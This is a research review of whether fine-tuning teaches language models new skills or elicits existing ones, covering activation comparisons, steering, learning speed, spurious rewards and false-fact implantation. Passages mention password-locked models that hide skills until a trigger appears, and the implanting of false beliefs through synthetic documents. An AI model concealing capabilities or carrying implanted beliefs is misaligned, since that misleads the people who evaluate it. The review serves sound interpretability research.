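An earlier study argued that post-training is superficial because it hardly changes the effective rank of a model's weights. Altaf added random changes of the same size to the weights. These hardly changed the effective rank either, but they cut the model's score on GSM8K, a test of school maths, from 60% to 5%. Effective rank therefore can't be relied on to show whether fine-tuning has taught a model a new skill.

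A new fact may need only a tiny edit. Let k be the activations, scaled to length one, that reach some weight matrix W when the model reads the name of a new bus. Replacing W with W + vkᵀ adds v to the output for that name and nothing for inputs whose activations are at right angles to k. With a suitable v, this rank-1 change could be enough for the model to name the manufacturer. Altaf's instruction training probably affected how the model answers more than what it knows, yet it changed all but about one weight in 100,000. Judging by the share of weights changed would therefore lead someone to classify the new fact as elicitation and the change in manner as teaching.

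Even a new direction in the weights doesn't necessarily carry a new skill. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) split each fine-tuned weight matrix into its singular directions and looked for strong ones unlike any in the pretrained matrix, which they call intruder dimensions. LoRA usually produced them, while full fine-tuning almost never did. The two methods reached equivalent accuracy on six text classification tasks, so the same gain came with or without new directions.

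The intruder dimensions were mostly a side effect of the training method. Their number depended on the learning rate and a LoRA scaling setting. It closely tracked how much the model forgot (a correlation of 0.97 in one set of runs) but had no significant relationship with test accuracy. In a Llama 2 model trained on maths, shrinking the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size reduced accuracy by 0.1% and forgetting by a third.

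### Comparing activations

Models with quite different weights can process text in similar ways, so researchers also compare activations. The usual measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced. Researchers run both models on the same inputs and record one layer's activations in matrices X and Y, with a row for each input. They subtract each column's average and calculate

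CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm. A score of 1 means the inputs are arranged the same way relative to one another in both models, apart from rotation, reflection and overall scale.

Suppose a layer has two activations, and four inputs give (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) in the base model. Fine-tuning leaves the first two unchanged but changes the last two to (0, 0), so this layer no longer distinguishes them. ‖XᵀY‖² is 18² = 324, ‖XᵀX‖ is √(18² + 2²), or about 18.1, and ‖YᵀY‖ is 18, so CKA is 0.994. If fine-tuning had instead swapped the activations for the last two inputs, CKA would be exactly 1, even though a later layer that read "yes" or "no" from the second activation would give the opposite answers.

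The score barely moves because CKA squares the strength of each direction, so the directions with the most variation dominate, as *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) explains. For the same reason, CKA can easily miss fine-tuning that matters only for a few inputs. If a model learns to respond to a password that appears in none of the test texts, its activations on those texts may hardly change. CKA can also be misleadingly low. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes work in which researchers pushed CKA to values chosen in advance while barely changing the models' behaviour.

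The content of the difference is often more informative than its size. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues studied 33 models, each fine-tuned on something narrow, such as made-up facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. Adding a magnified version of this average to the cake model's activations made it write about cake baking when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

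An AI agent that could see these results and send five prompts to both models identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The topic of the training can be identified from these traces, but not whether the model learned anything new. Training on false baking facts left readable traces, and those facts were certainly new to the models. Training on number sequences that made a model favour cats also left readable traces, though that model could presumably write fondly about cats before the training. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting that occurs because all the training examples share a theme. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text mostly removed the traces, though the models sometimes learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers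 many topics, left little or no trace.

Other methods break activations into features, patterns that ideally each have one recognisable meaning, and look for features that only the fine-tuned model has. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary of features for both models. A feature that seems exclusive to one model may partly result from how researchers trained the dictionary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy example with known features, in which a gap between shared and exclusive features appeared with one dictionary size but disappeared with a larger dictionary and fewer true features. Even correctly identified features may reflect the fine-tuning text rather than the fine-tuned model. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), some researchers therefore retrain the dictionary in stages, changing the text and the model separately.

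*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) also tests whether the features it finds cause changes in the model's behaviour. Simpler methods may be enough to describe how two models behave differently. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that having a language model describe the differences worked about as well as a feature-based approach.

### Does the same machinery do the work?

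Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, compared how models keep track of objects. A typical prompt lists the contents of seven boxes ("The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q…") and asks what one of them contains. Llama-7B was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, one with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning, scored 82%, though neither had been trained on this task.

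To find the parts of the model responsible, the researchers replaced signals between attention heads, the components that move information between words, with signals from a scrambled question. They kept the 72 heads where this hurt performance most. Together, these heads form a circuit that finds the position of the right object and then retrieves the object from that position. The circuit still scored 66% when the researchers replaced every other head's output with its average.

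The same 72 heads scored 73% in the LoRA model and 72% in the other, or nearly 90% of each full model's accuracy. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism. But the 90% figure overstates how much of the improvement came from the original circuit, because it includes the 66% accuracy the circuit had before fine-tuning. The original heads account for only 6 or 7 of the 16 points that fine-tuning added. When the researchers searched the fine-tuned models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads, roughly containing the original 72. The extra heads do the same jobs as the old ones, so "strengthened" is still a fair description, but fine-tuning also added many heads to the circuit.

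The researchers then copied activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B as it answered the same question. Copying the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models.

This kind of causal test is better evidence than distance or similarity, because it can show which part of the change produced the gain. If a small intervention in the base model reproduces the gain, the base model must already have had everything else the skill required. But the strength of the evidence depends on what the intervention supplies. Copying the final layer's activations from the fine-tuned model would transfer any skill, even one that fine-tuning had taught from scratch, because those activations already contain the answer.

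The fetching heads come close to this problem, since their output encodes the right object. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass along the object's position is a better test, because Llama still has to fetch the object. This also raised accuracy substantially, though not all the way. Llama could evidently use better information about position, which supports elicitation. But it was already right two-thirds of the time, so the experiment can't show what happens inside a model that starts with no ability.

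### Steering the base model

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to rebuild the gains of reasoning training without changing the base model's weights. They used "thinking models", which write out long chains of reasoning, and worked in three steps:

1. They sorted the sentences in a thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories. The categories are meant to capture kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal.
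2. For each category, they trained a steering vector to push the base model towards that kind of step.
3. They let the base model write the answer with the thinking model running alongside. Whenever the two disagreed about the next token, the thinking model's activations determined the category, and the researchers added the matching vector to the base model's activations.

They then measured how much of the gap between the base and thinking models this closed, much like the performance gap recovered in the weak-to-strong experiments. Some of the MATH500 results were:

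| Base model | Thinking model's training | Base | Steered | Thinking | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

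Across three maths benchmarks, steering recovered an average of about 76% of the gap for models trained with reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled models. The two 32-billion-parameter rows give the fairest comparison because they share a base model and have similar gaps to close. The direction of the vectors mattered. Random vectors of the same size made the base model worse, and choosing categories at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%.

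Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already knows, while distillation also teaches new ones. This fits the repeated-sampling results, in which distillation expanded the range of problems models could solve much more than reinforcement learning did.

However, part of the recovered gap probably has little to do with reasoning. On GSM8K, they score the untrained Qwen2.5-7B at 71.5% and the larger Qwen2.5-32B at only 69.5%, which suggests that something other than maths ability was limiting the scores. Kulkarni and colleagues got 88% from the same 7-billion-parameter model, also without training and with greedy decoding. Steering raised the 7B model's score to 90.7%, which is 19 points above the lower baseline but less than 3 above the higher one. The vectors may partly be helping the model to give a proper answer.

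The steered model also relies on the thinking model, which reads every token and chooses when and how to intervene. Venhoff and colleagues argue that steering so few tokens, about 5% to 12% for the models trained with reinforcement learning, can't supply the answers. But 30 choices among 15 categories carry up to about 117 bits, and the answer to a school maths problem needs perhaps 10. Vectors for general kinds of reasoning step are unlikely to pass on answers in this way, but they could well pass on good judgement about what to do next, which is much of what makes someone good at maths. If a small classifier reading only the base model's activations could choose the steps equally well, the case for elicitation would be much stronger.

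When steering recovers only part of the gain from fine-tuning, the rest remains unexplained. With Qwen2.5-32B, steering closed 60% of the MATH500 gap between the base model and the model trained with reinforcement learning. The other 40% could come from skills the base model lacked, or from skills it had that a few vectors at one layer couldn't bring out. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery figures for distillation are ambiguous in the same way. Recovery from distillation was also higher in larger base models, which might already be able to use more of the teacher's methods or might just be easier to steer.

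Researchers could narrow this down by running the same procedure on a password-locked model, which certainly has the skill. If steering recovered only 60% of the hidden performance there too, recovering 60% in another model would not be evidence that it lacked any of the skill.

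## Does a model learn faster what it already half knows?

Probes and weight comparisons use snapshots of a model, but researchers can also track which items it learns first during training. They sort the items by how well the base model knows them, fine-tune on all of them together, and compare how many passes through the data each group takes to learn. If the model half knows a fact, training only has to strengthen it, which should be quicker than storing a new one. Unlike label-count curves for whole tasks, this method compares items within a single run, so the learning rate and format are the same for every item.

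### Four degrees of knowing

The method comes from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, an earlier study by the lead researcher of *Inside-Out*. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and EntityQuestions, a set of questions such as "Where is Paris located?" that the model has to answer from memory. They asked each question with ten different prompts, each containing four solved examples of the same kind of question. For each prompt they collected the model's greedy answer and 16 randomly sampled ones, or 170 answers per question, and sorted the questions into four categories:

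| Category | The base model's answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Greedy answer right with every prompt | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Greedy answer right with some prompts | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Greedy answer never right, but at least one sampled answer is | 17% |
| Unknown | All 170 answers wrong | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts for 50 passes, by which time it got every training question right. It fitted the unknown facts much more slowly. Accuracy on separate questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when the model had fitted most of the known facts but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. The researchers kept the mix of question types constant, which matters because some types are far easier. The model firmly knew the answer to 56% of questions about which country a place is in, but only 5% of questions about where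 someone was born.

Once the model did learn the unknown facts, it got worse at others. The test questions shared no people, places or answers with the training set, so the model could get them right only by using what it had learned in pretraining. A simple formula fitted test accuracy well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and U is the same share for unknown facts. In a half-and-half mixture, fitting all the unknown facts raises U to 0.5, which should lower accuracy by about 4 points (half of 8.3). Accuracy did fall from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% at the end. It also fell on seven kinds of question that never appeared in training, but there the predicted drop for a full unit of U is 3.0 points instead of 8.3.

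Gekhman and colleagues also trained the model on one category at a time. One might expect the best-known facts to make the best training examples, but the partly known ones did better:

| Facts in the training set | Test accuracy at its peak | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% |

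Most of the advantage came from other partly known facts. The model got 69.9% of those right after training on MaybeKnown examples and 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown ones. This gain is good evidence of elicitation. Perhaps training on facts that are hard to retrieve makes the model better at retrieving others like them.

### What later work changed

The 2024 study used only one model, but Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The models fitted the known facts within a pass or two over the training data, then learned the unknown ones more slowly while losing facts they had known. In the smallest model, accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set fell by about 15 points from its peak, but it didn't fall when the researchers left out the unknown facts.

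But they explain the losses differently. The 2024 study suggested that training on unknown facts may teach a model to give answers it has no basis for. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by inventing places and assigning each to a real country. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), while others had random codes. After training on a million invented facts, the model's score on real places fell by 39 points with the realistic names and by no more than 4 with the codes. The model learned the new facts completely in both cases, so if the losses came from learning to give baseless answers, they should have been similar. More likely, learning about Bergadena disturbs what the model has stored about places with similar names.

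Errors on old facts are therefore an unreliable sign that a model has learned something new. The researchers also prevented most of these errors by penalising the model for drifting from the answers it gave after one pass of training. With the penalty, the drop in accuracy on old facts shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned nearly as many new facts.

Another of their experiments separates known facts from unknown ones better than learning speed does. When they trained only the attention layers of the smallest model, it got 95% of the known training facts right and 1% of the unknown ones. With standard training, it eventually learned about 95% of the unknown facts too. Training all the attention weights in the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters still taught them enough new facts to cause forgetting, so the researchers had to restrict training to one type of attention matrix.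 Anyone using this as a diagnostic would have to find the right restriction for each model.

Kaplan and colleagues trained only on HighlyKnown and Unknown facts, so they didn't retest the advantage of partly known ones. But one of their results fits it. Training only on HighlyKnown facts cut accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from about 15% to 4% or 5%, so fine-tuning that elicits some facts can apparently make others harder to recall.

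### Medical codes

Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi measured speed more directly in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026). They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 800 terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of medical signs with a code for each (ataxia is HP:0001251). They counted a term as latent if at least one of 50 sampled answers gave the right code before training. Greedy decoding gave the right code for only 22 terms before training and for 72% after 20 passes.

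The model took an average of 2.9 passes to learn a term with latent knowledge and 11.4 to learn one without. Terms that the base model got right in at least 10% of samples took 1.0 passes. After adjusting for how common the terms were, the estimated hazard ratio was 2.72. This means that, among terms the model hadn't yet learned, it was on average 2.7 times as likely to learn one with latent knowledge in any given pass as one without.

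They call latent knowledge the strongest predictor, but that ranking depends on how they scaled the other predictors. Each standard deviation increase in the number of diseases linked to a term multiplies the rate by 2.42. Going from one standard deviation below average to one above therefore multiplies it by 2.42², or about 5.9, which is more than latent knowledge does.

They also trained the model on 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a similar catalogue for genes, and tested it on held-out terms. Of the 379 held-out terms it had got wrong before training, it got 22 right at some point during training. Latent terms were far more likely to be among these, with a hazard ratio of about 14. The training set didn't give the codes for the held-out terms, so elicitation is the natural explanation. However, a term counted if the model got it right after any one of 20 passes, so the model may have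 got some of the 22 right only briefly.

The model got 43 Gene Ontology terms right at the start and later got 24 of them wrong at least once. Including a term in the training set reduced the rate at which the model lost it by about 90%. Latent knowledge made no detectable difference, but 43 terms are too few to conclude much from. Kaplan and colleagues tested far more facts and found that their smallest model lost 21 points on facts it partly knew and 13 on facts it knew well, so a model is probably less likely to lose a fact it knows more firmly.

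### Two facts and their loss curves

Half-known facts may finish first simply because they start closer to the end. Take two of Gekhman and colleagues' questions, with invented probabilities. Suppose the base model gives the capital of Toledo District (Punta Gorda) a probability of 1/4, and the location of Benedict (Hubbard County) a probability of 1/1,024. The losses are 2 bits and 10 bits. Now suppose each pass multiplies the odds of either right answer by four:

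| Passes | Punta Gorda: probability | Loss (bits) | Hubbard County: probability | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 2.0 | 0.1% | 10.0 |
| 1 | 57% | 0.8 | 0.4% | 8.0 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.2 | 1.5% | 6.0 |
| 3 | 96% | 0.1 | 6% | 4.1 |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 0.0 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 6 | nearly 100% | 0.0 | 80% | 0.3 |

The first answer's probability rises above 50% after one training pass and the second's after five, even though training pushes equally hard on both. A researcher who recorded only when each answer first came out right would say the model learned the first fact five times as fast.

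This weakens the ontology result as a test of latent knowledge. Sampling a model 50 times roughly measures the probability it assigns to the right answer, and terms that start with a higher probability will nearly always be learned sooner. A more informative test would compare facts that start at the same loss. If two facts both start at 10 bits, and one drops to 0.3 bits in two passes while the other takes six, the model probably had something stored about the first that the sampling missed.

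### How far a new fact spreads

The starting probability also predicts a side effect of learning, in which the model uses a word from the new text where it doesn't belong. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) used 1,320 short texts, each built around one of 12 keywords for colours, places, jobs or foods. They trained a model on one text at a time, mixed with ordinary training data. After training on a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, the model started giving vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. The researchers measured this spread by how many times more likely the keyword had become, averaged over prompts on the same theme.

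Of the eight measurements Sun and colleagues tried, the best predictor of whether a keyword would spread to other prompts was the probability the model assigned to it in its original text before training. Keywords with a probability below about one in a thousand spread, and those above that mostly didn't. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and in one test it appeared after the model had seen the text only three times. Adding sentences that led up to the keyword more gradually made it less surprising and reduced the spread by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two. Sun and colleagues couldn't explain the mechanism.

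Spread might therefore be a second sign that a fact was new to the model. But a low keyword probability measures surprise, and a statement can also be surprising because it contradicts something the model knows well, as in experiments that implant false facts.

### Slow for other reasons

In the ontology study, rare terms took longer to learn even after researchers adjusted for latent knowledge. Long answers may also take longer to learn, because every token has to be right. If a model gets each token right 90% of the time, it gets a five-token answer right only 59% of the time. The ontology codes all have the same format, so length can't explain much of the difference in that study. Length might explain part of the gap in the 2024 study, which balanced its mixtures by type of question rather than by the length or rarity of the answer.

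A model can also learn slowly because it lacks the machinery for recalling a certain kind of fact. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on invented biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li. The loss on personal details first fell to the level of a model that knows only how common each answer is. It stayed there for a long time before the model began to learn about individuals. During this plateau, the model developed attention patterns that connect a person's name to the detail it has to predict. When the researchers gave an untrained model the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared. The untrained model knew nothing about these people, so fast learning can reflect a good system for storing facts rather than prior knowledge of them.

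The sorting can mistake lucky guesses for knowledge, and it can miss knowledge that the model rarely expresses. One of the WeaklyKnown examples in the 2024 study asks what kind of work Scott McGrew does, and the right answer is "journalist". If a model that had never heard of McGrew guessed "journalist" 3% of the time, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of 160 sampled answers was right. A model is unlikely to guess a seven-digit medical code, so the latent group in the ontology study is more trustworthy. But if a model gives the right code 1% of the time, 50 samples would miss it in about 60% of cases.

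A larger problem is that a model may fail the sorting question about a fact it has stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. By that measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. But without reasoning first, they couldn't reliably answer questions about roughly a quarter to a third of them. Models had more trouble with rare facts and with questions that reversed the order in which the passage gave the information. Rewording a question made no significant difference, so a sorting procedure that only varies the wording would probably still miss the same facts.

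Calderon and colleagues did no fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether a model would learn such facts quickly. Researchers could find out by splitting the Unknown group according to whether the model can complete the original passage. If the model learned the stored facts no faster than the others, slow learning would be poor evidence that a fact was new.

### One fact at a time, and skills

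Even when groups differ greatly in average learning speed, speed is weak evidence of whether the model had latent knowledge of a single fact. The averages in the ontology study imply that only about 60 of the 800 terms had latent knowledge. The model learned at most about 13 of those terms per pass. In the fourth pass, it learned about 70 of the other terms, so at least five in six of the terms it learned in that pass had shown no sign of latent knowledge, even though the fourth pass is early for that group. The number of passes also depends on the learning rate and the size of the training set, so "learned in three passes" can't be interpreted without a comparison group from the same run.

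Skills are harder still to test this way. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi point out that their method needs a definite moment at which the model has learned something, such as the first correct code, and that reasoning has no single criterion of this kind. Researchers could sort maths problems by how often the base model solves them and measure how quickly the model learns each group. But maths problems aren't independent in the way that medical codes are. Practice on easy problems may help with hard ones, so the model might quickly learn to solve a problem that the base model never solved. It could also memorise a training solution without getting any better at maths.

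With reinforcement learning, the comparison is close to circular, because the problems the base model already solves most often also produce the most rewards to learn from. A fairer test would compare two kinds of problem with the same starting success rate and measure progress on new problems of each kind. Even then, the model might learn one kind faster only because it is closer to something else the model can do, as in Meng and colleagues' number tasks.

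## What if the training signal is wrong or contradicts what the model believes?

The learning-speed experiments trained models on correct answers, but training on wrong ones can be just as informative. If a model gets better at maths after training on random or incorrect feedback, the improvement can't have come from information in the feedback, so the model presumably had the ability already. If a model accepts a statement that contradicts its pretraining and reasons from it in new situations, the training must have supplied something new.

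### Gains from coin flips

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, but replaced the reward for correct answers with progressively worse ones. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training. These were its gains:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 points |
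| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

Under the wrong-answer reward, the model trained only on problems where its most common answer was marked wrong, and it was rewarded for giving that answer.

Coin flips contain no information about maths, just as random labels have an EDL of zero, but the coin flips still produced nearly three-quarters of the gain that correct answers did. Correct answers may have contributed more than the remaining 8 points, because the two runs may have improved in different ways.

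Much of the gain came from the model's existing habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, it did this in 65% of its MATH500 answers. It had no way to run the code, so it wrote down the output it expected. It got 61% of those answers right, compared with 28% of the others. Coin-flip rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 96%. With correct rewards, that share rose at first and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in words.

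Shao and colleagues also produced the habit without training. When they made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the score rose by 15 points. The same opening cost Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct about 22 points. Random and incorrect rewards mostly failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, and sometimes made them worse. (Qwen also needed far fewer trainable parameters than Llama in the TinyLoRA experiments.)

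A prompt unrelated to the task improved the same model's score even more than the Python opening did. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, reports a gain of 19.4 points over the default prompt, almost as much as the coin flips added. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who include *Spurious Rewards* in their critique of papers with low baselines, argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least beat ordinary prompting, which requires no training. I think that's right, and it makes the result less mysterious. The untrained model could already do much better than 49.4%, and many different interventions were enough to show it.

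### How can random rewards push a model anywhere?

GRPO compares each answer's reward with the average for its group, so random rewards should raise each answer's probability as often as they lower it. But GRPO also uses clipping, which stops it from pushing a token's probability further once that probability has moved more than a set amount, typically 20%, since the model sampled the answers.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 85%. Once the probability falls below a lower limit of 68%, GRPO stops pushing it down but can still push it up. The reverse would happen above the upper limit, but that limit is 102%, which no probability can reach. Over many random updates, the token's probability therefore drifts upwards. For a token at 50%, the limits are 40% and 60%, which are both reachable, so the two effects roughly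 cancel. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

Shao and colleagues first called the exact mechanism an open question, but their 2026 revision gives clipping as the explanation. Without clipping, the gains no longer appeared reliably, and individual runs improved or worsened by chance. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that two other algorithms, RLOO and REBEL, left performance flat under random rewards, while GRPO and a related method could raise or lower it considerably. In a toy problem unrelated to language, GRPO also favoured choices that were already likely.

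Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. That comparison is weaker than it looks because, under random rewards, the ordinary part keeps changing direction and mostly cancels out, while a small push in a constant direction adds up.

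Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. Suppose 12 of a group's 16 answers are right. Correct rewards would give those 12 a combined advantage over the group average of 12 × (1 − 12/16) = 3. By their formula, random rewards lose an average of 3. If only 8 answers are right, the advantage is 4 and the average loss is also 4. The stronger model loses less, but on average both models lose the whole advantage. This may explain why strong models stay stable under random rewards, but not why they improve.

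The mechanism is unsettled, but every proposed mechanism works on behaviour the model already had, and that fact matters more for deciding between elicitation and teaching than which mechanism is right.

### Memorised test questions

Training may have surfaced memorized answers rather than mathematical ability. Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 question and let it continue. It reproduced the rest of the question word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete questions. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench questions released after the Qwen model, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%. Qwen's pretraining text evidently included much of MATH500, a problem known as contamination.

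They then generated arithmetic problems of up to 20 steps that no model could have seen, and repeated the training on those with 5 and 10 steps. Correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, until its typical answer scored higher than the best of 16 attempts it made before the training. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best. The researchers conclude that spurious rewards had helped Qwen recall MATH500 answers.

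But the long arithmetic in this experiment differs from competition problems in type as well as novelty, so a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. New competition problems make a fairer comparison. Shao and colleagues tested on AIME 2025, which is newer than all the models in their study. Correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. This also suggests that the large gains on MATH500 depended partly on memory.

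Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the memorised answers inside the model. As they trained Qwen with incorrect rewards, it gave higher probabilities to the correct MATH500 answers but lower probabilities to the text as a whole. In Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell. The researchers traced the recall of answers to a few middle layers, and could raise or lower Qwen's scores on the contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening certain neurons there.

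But they counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would include questions it got right because it had switched to Python. They also treated Minerva Math as contaminated because its scores changed so much. In Wu, Zhang and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 0.4% of Minerva questions when given the first 60% of each, so memorised questions are a poor explanation for a large gain there.

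Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, because a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 also improved, from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH500 in one run before the training became unstable. But they describe both that model's base and its teacher as contaminated, so it isn't a clear counterexample. Their result for the small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is more useful evidence that contamination alone isn't enough, because that model may well have seen the same test questions yet didn't gain much.

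Recalling an answer is still elicitation, because the model had the answer before fine-tuning, but what is elicited is a fact rather than a skill. Someone who takes the higher score as evidence of a latent skill will expect the model to solve new problems that it can't. Any method that relies on Qwen and MATH500 has this weakness, including repeated sampling, because the model may have remembered the answer in an attempt that seems to have succeeded by luck.

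### Wrong labels that were right

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, examined 20 of the "incorrect" labels from *Spurious Rewards* and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and the original checker sometimes failed to match equivalent answers written in different forms. They used GPT-5 models and manual checks to remove the correct labels, about 16% of the total, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B again.

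A model trained on truly wrong labels scored 9 points lower than one trained on clean data, compared with a 5-point gap in the original study. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Zhu and Kang go too far in calling the earlier findings invalid, because their model still beat the untrained one when each had a single attempt. It fell behind when each had several, so the training had made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve. This is still elicitation, though the effect is smaller than Shao and colleagues reported.

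Zhu and Kang also found that training on random labels left the model performing well below its starting point. This is consistent with the coin-flip result because the randomness was different. A coin flip rewards half of all answers, whatever they are, whereas they gave each problem a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 as its answer and rewarded the model only for matching it.

A wrong label can also be harmless. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) points out that a label in RLVR has an effect only if the model sometimes produces that answer. Otherwise the model learns nothing from that problem. A dataset with half its labels wrong may therefore contain much less misleading feedback than it seems to. In SFT, the model is trained to imitate every wrong label, so tolerance of bad labels in RLVR is little evidence of tolerance in SFT.

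Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, varied the share of wrong labels and compared Qwen with Llama. Llama's results on new maths problems got worse once half the labels were wrong. But its rewards during training were about the same however many labels were wrong, which suggests it was memorising the wrong answers. Qwen had the same problem on graph puzzles, which are rare in pretraining text. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu and colleagues likewise found that the strange effects of spurious rewards depend on whether the base model can already do the task when sampled repeatedly.

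Rahman and colleagues then gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model further pretraining on maths, followed by SFT on written-out reasoning. After this, the model could learn from noisy rewards where it had previously failed. This is better evidence than a comparison between two companies' models, which differ in many other ways. The SFT was necessary and the extra pretraining only strengthened its effect, so Llama may have lacked a habit of reasoning properly more than knowledge of maths.

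The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including spurious rewards as a control in future studies. This is a good control because if random rewards produce most of a gain, correct answers weren't needed for that part. But if only correct rewards work, the model may have learned something new, or it may have needed accurate feedback to find a skill it already had. Qwen's improvement at long arithmetic could be either, since the model could already do the single steps.

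### Implanting false facts

For the opposite test, researchers need something that the model can't already believe. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used false facts. For each one, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, set in a world where the fact was true. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They did this for 24 facts in four categories:

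| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's pretraining data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The researchers tested whether the model believed an implanted claim or was only repeating it. One false claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for bakery kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, then checked whether its answers fitted the false temperature. They also challenged the belief by telling the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first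 principles, asking it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and having Claude argue against the claim over four turns. Finally, they used probes trained on ordinary true and false statements to see which kind the implanted claim resembled.

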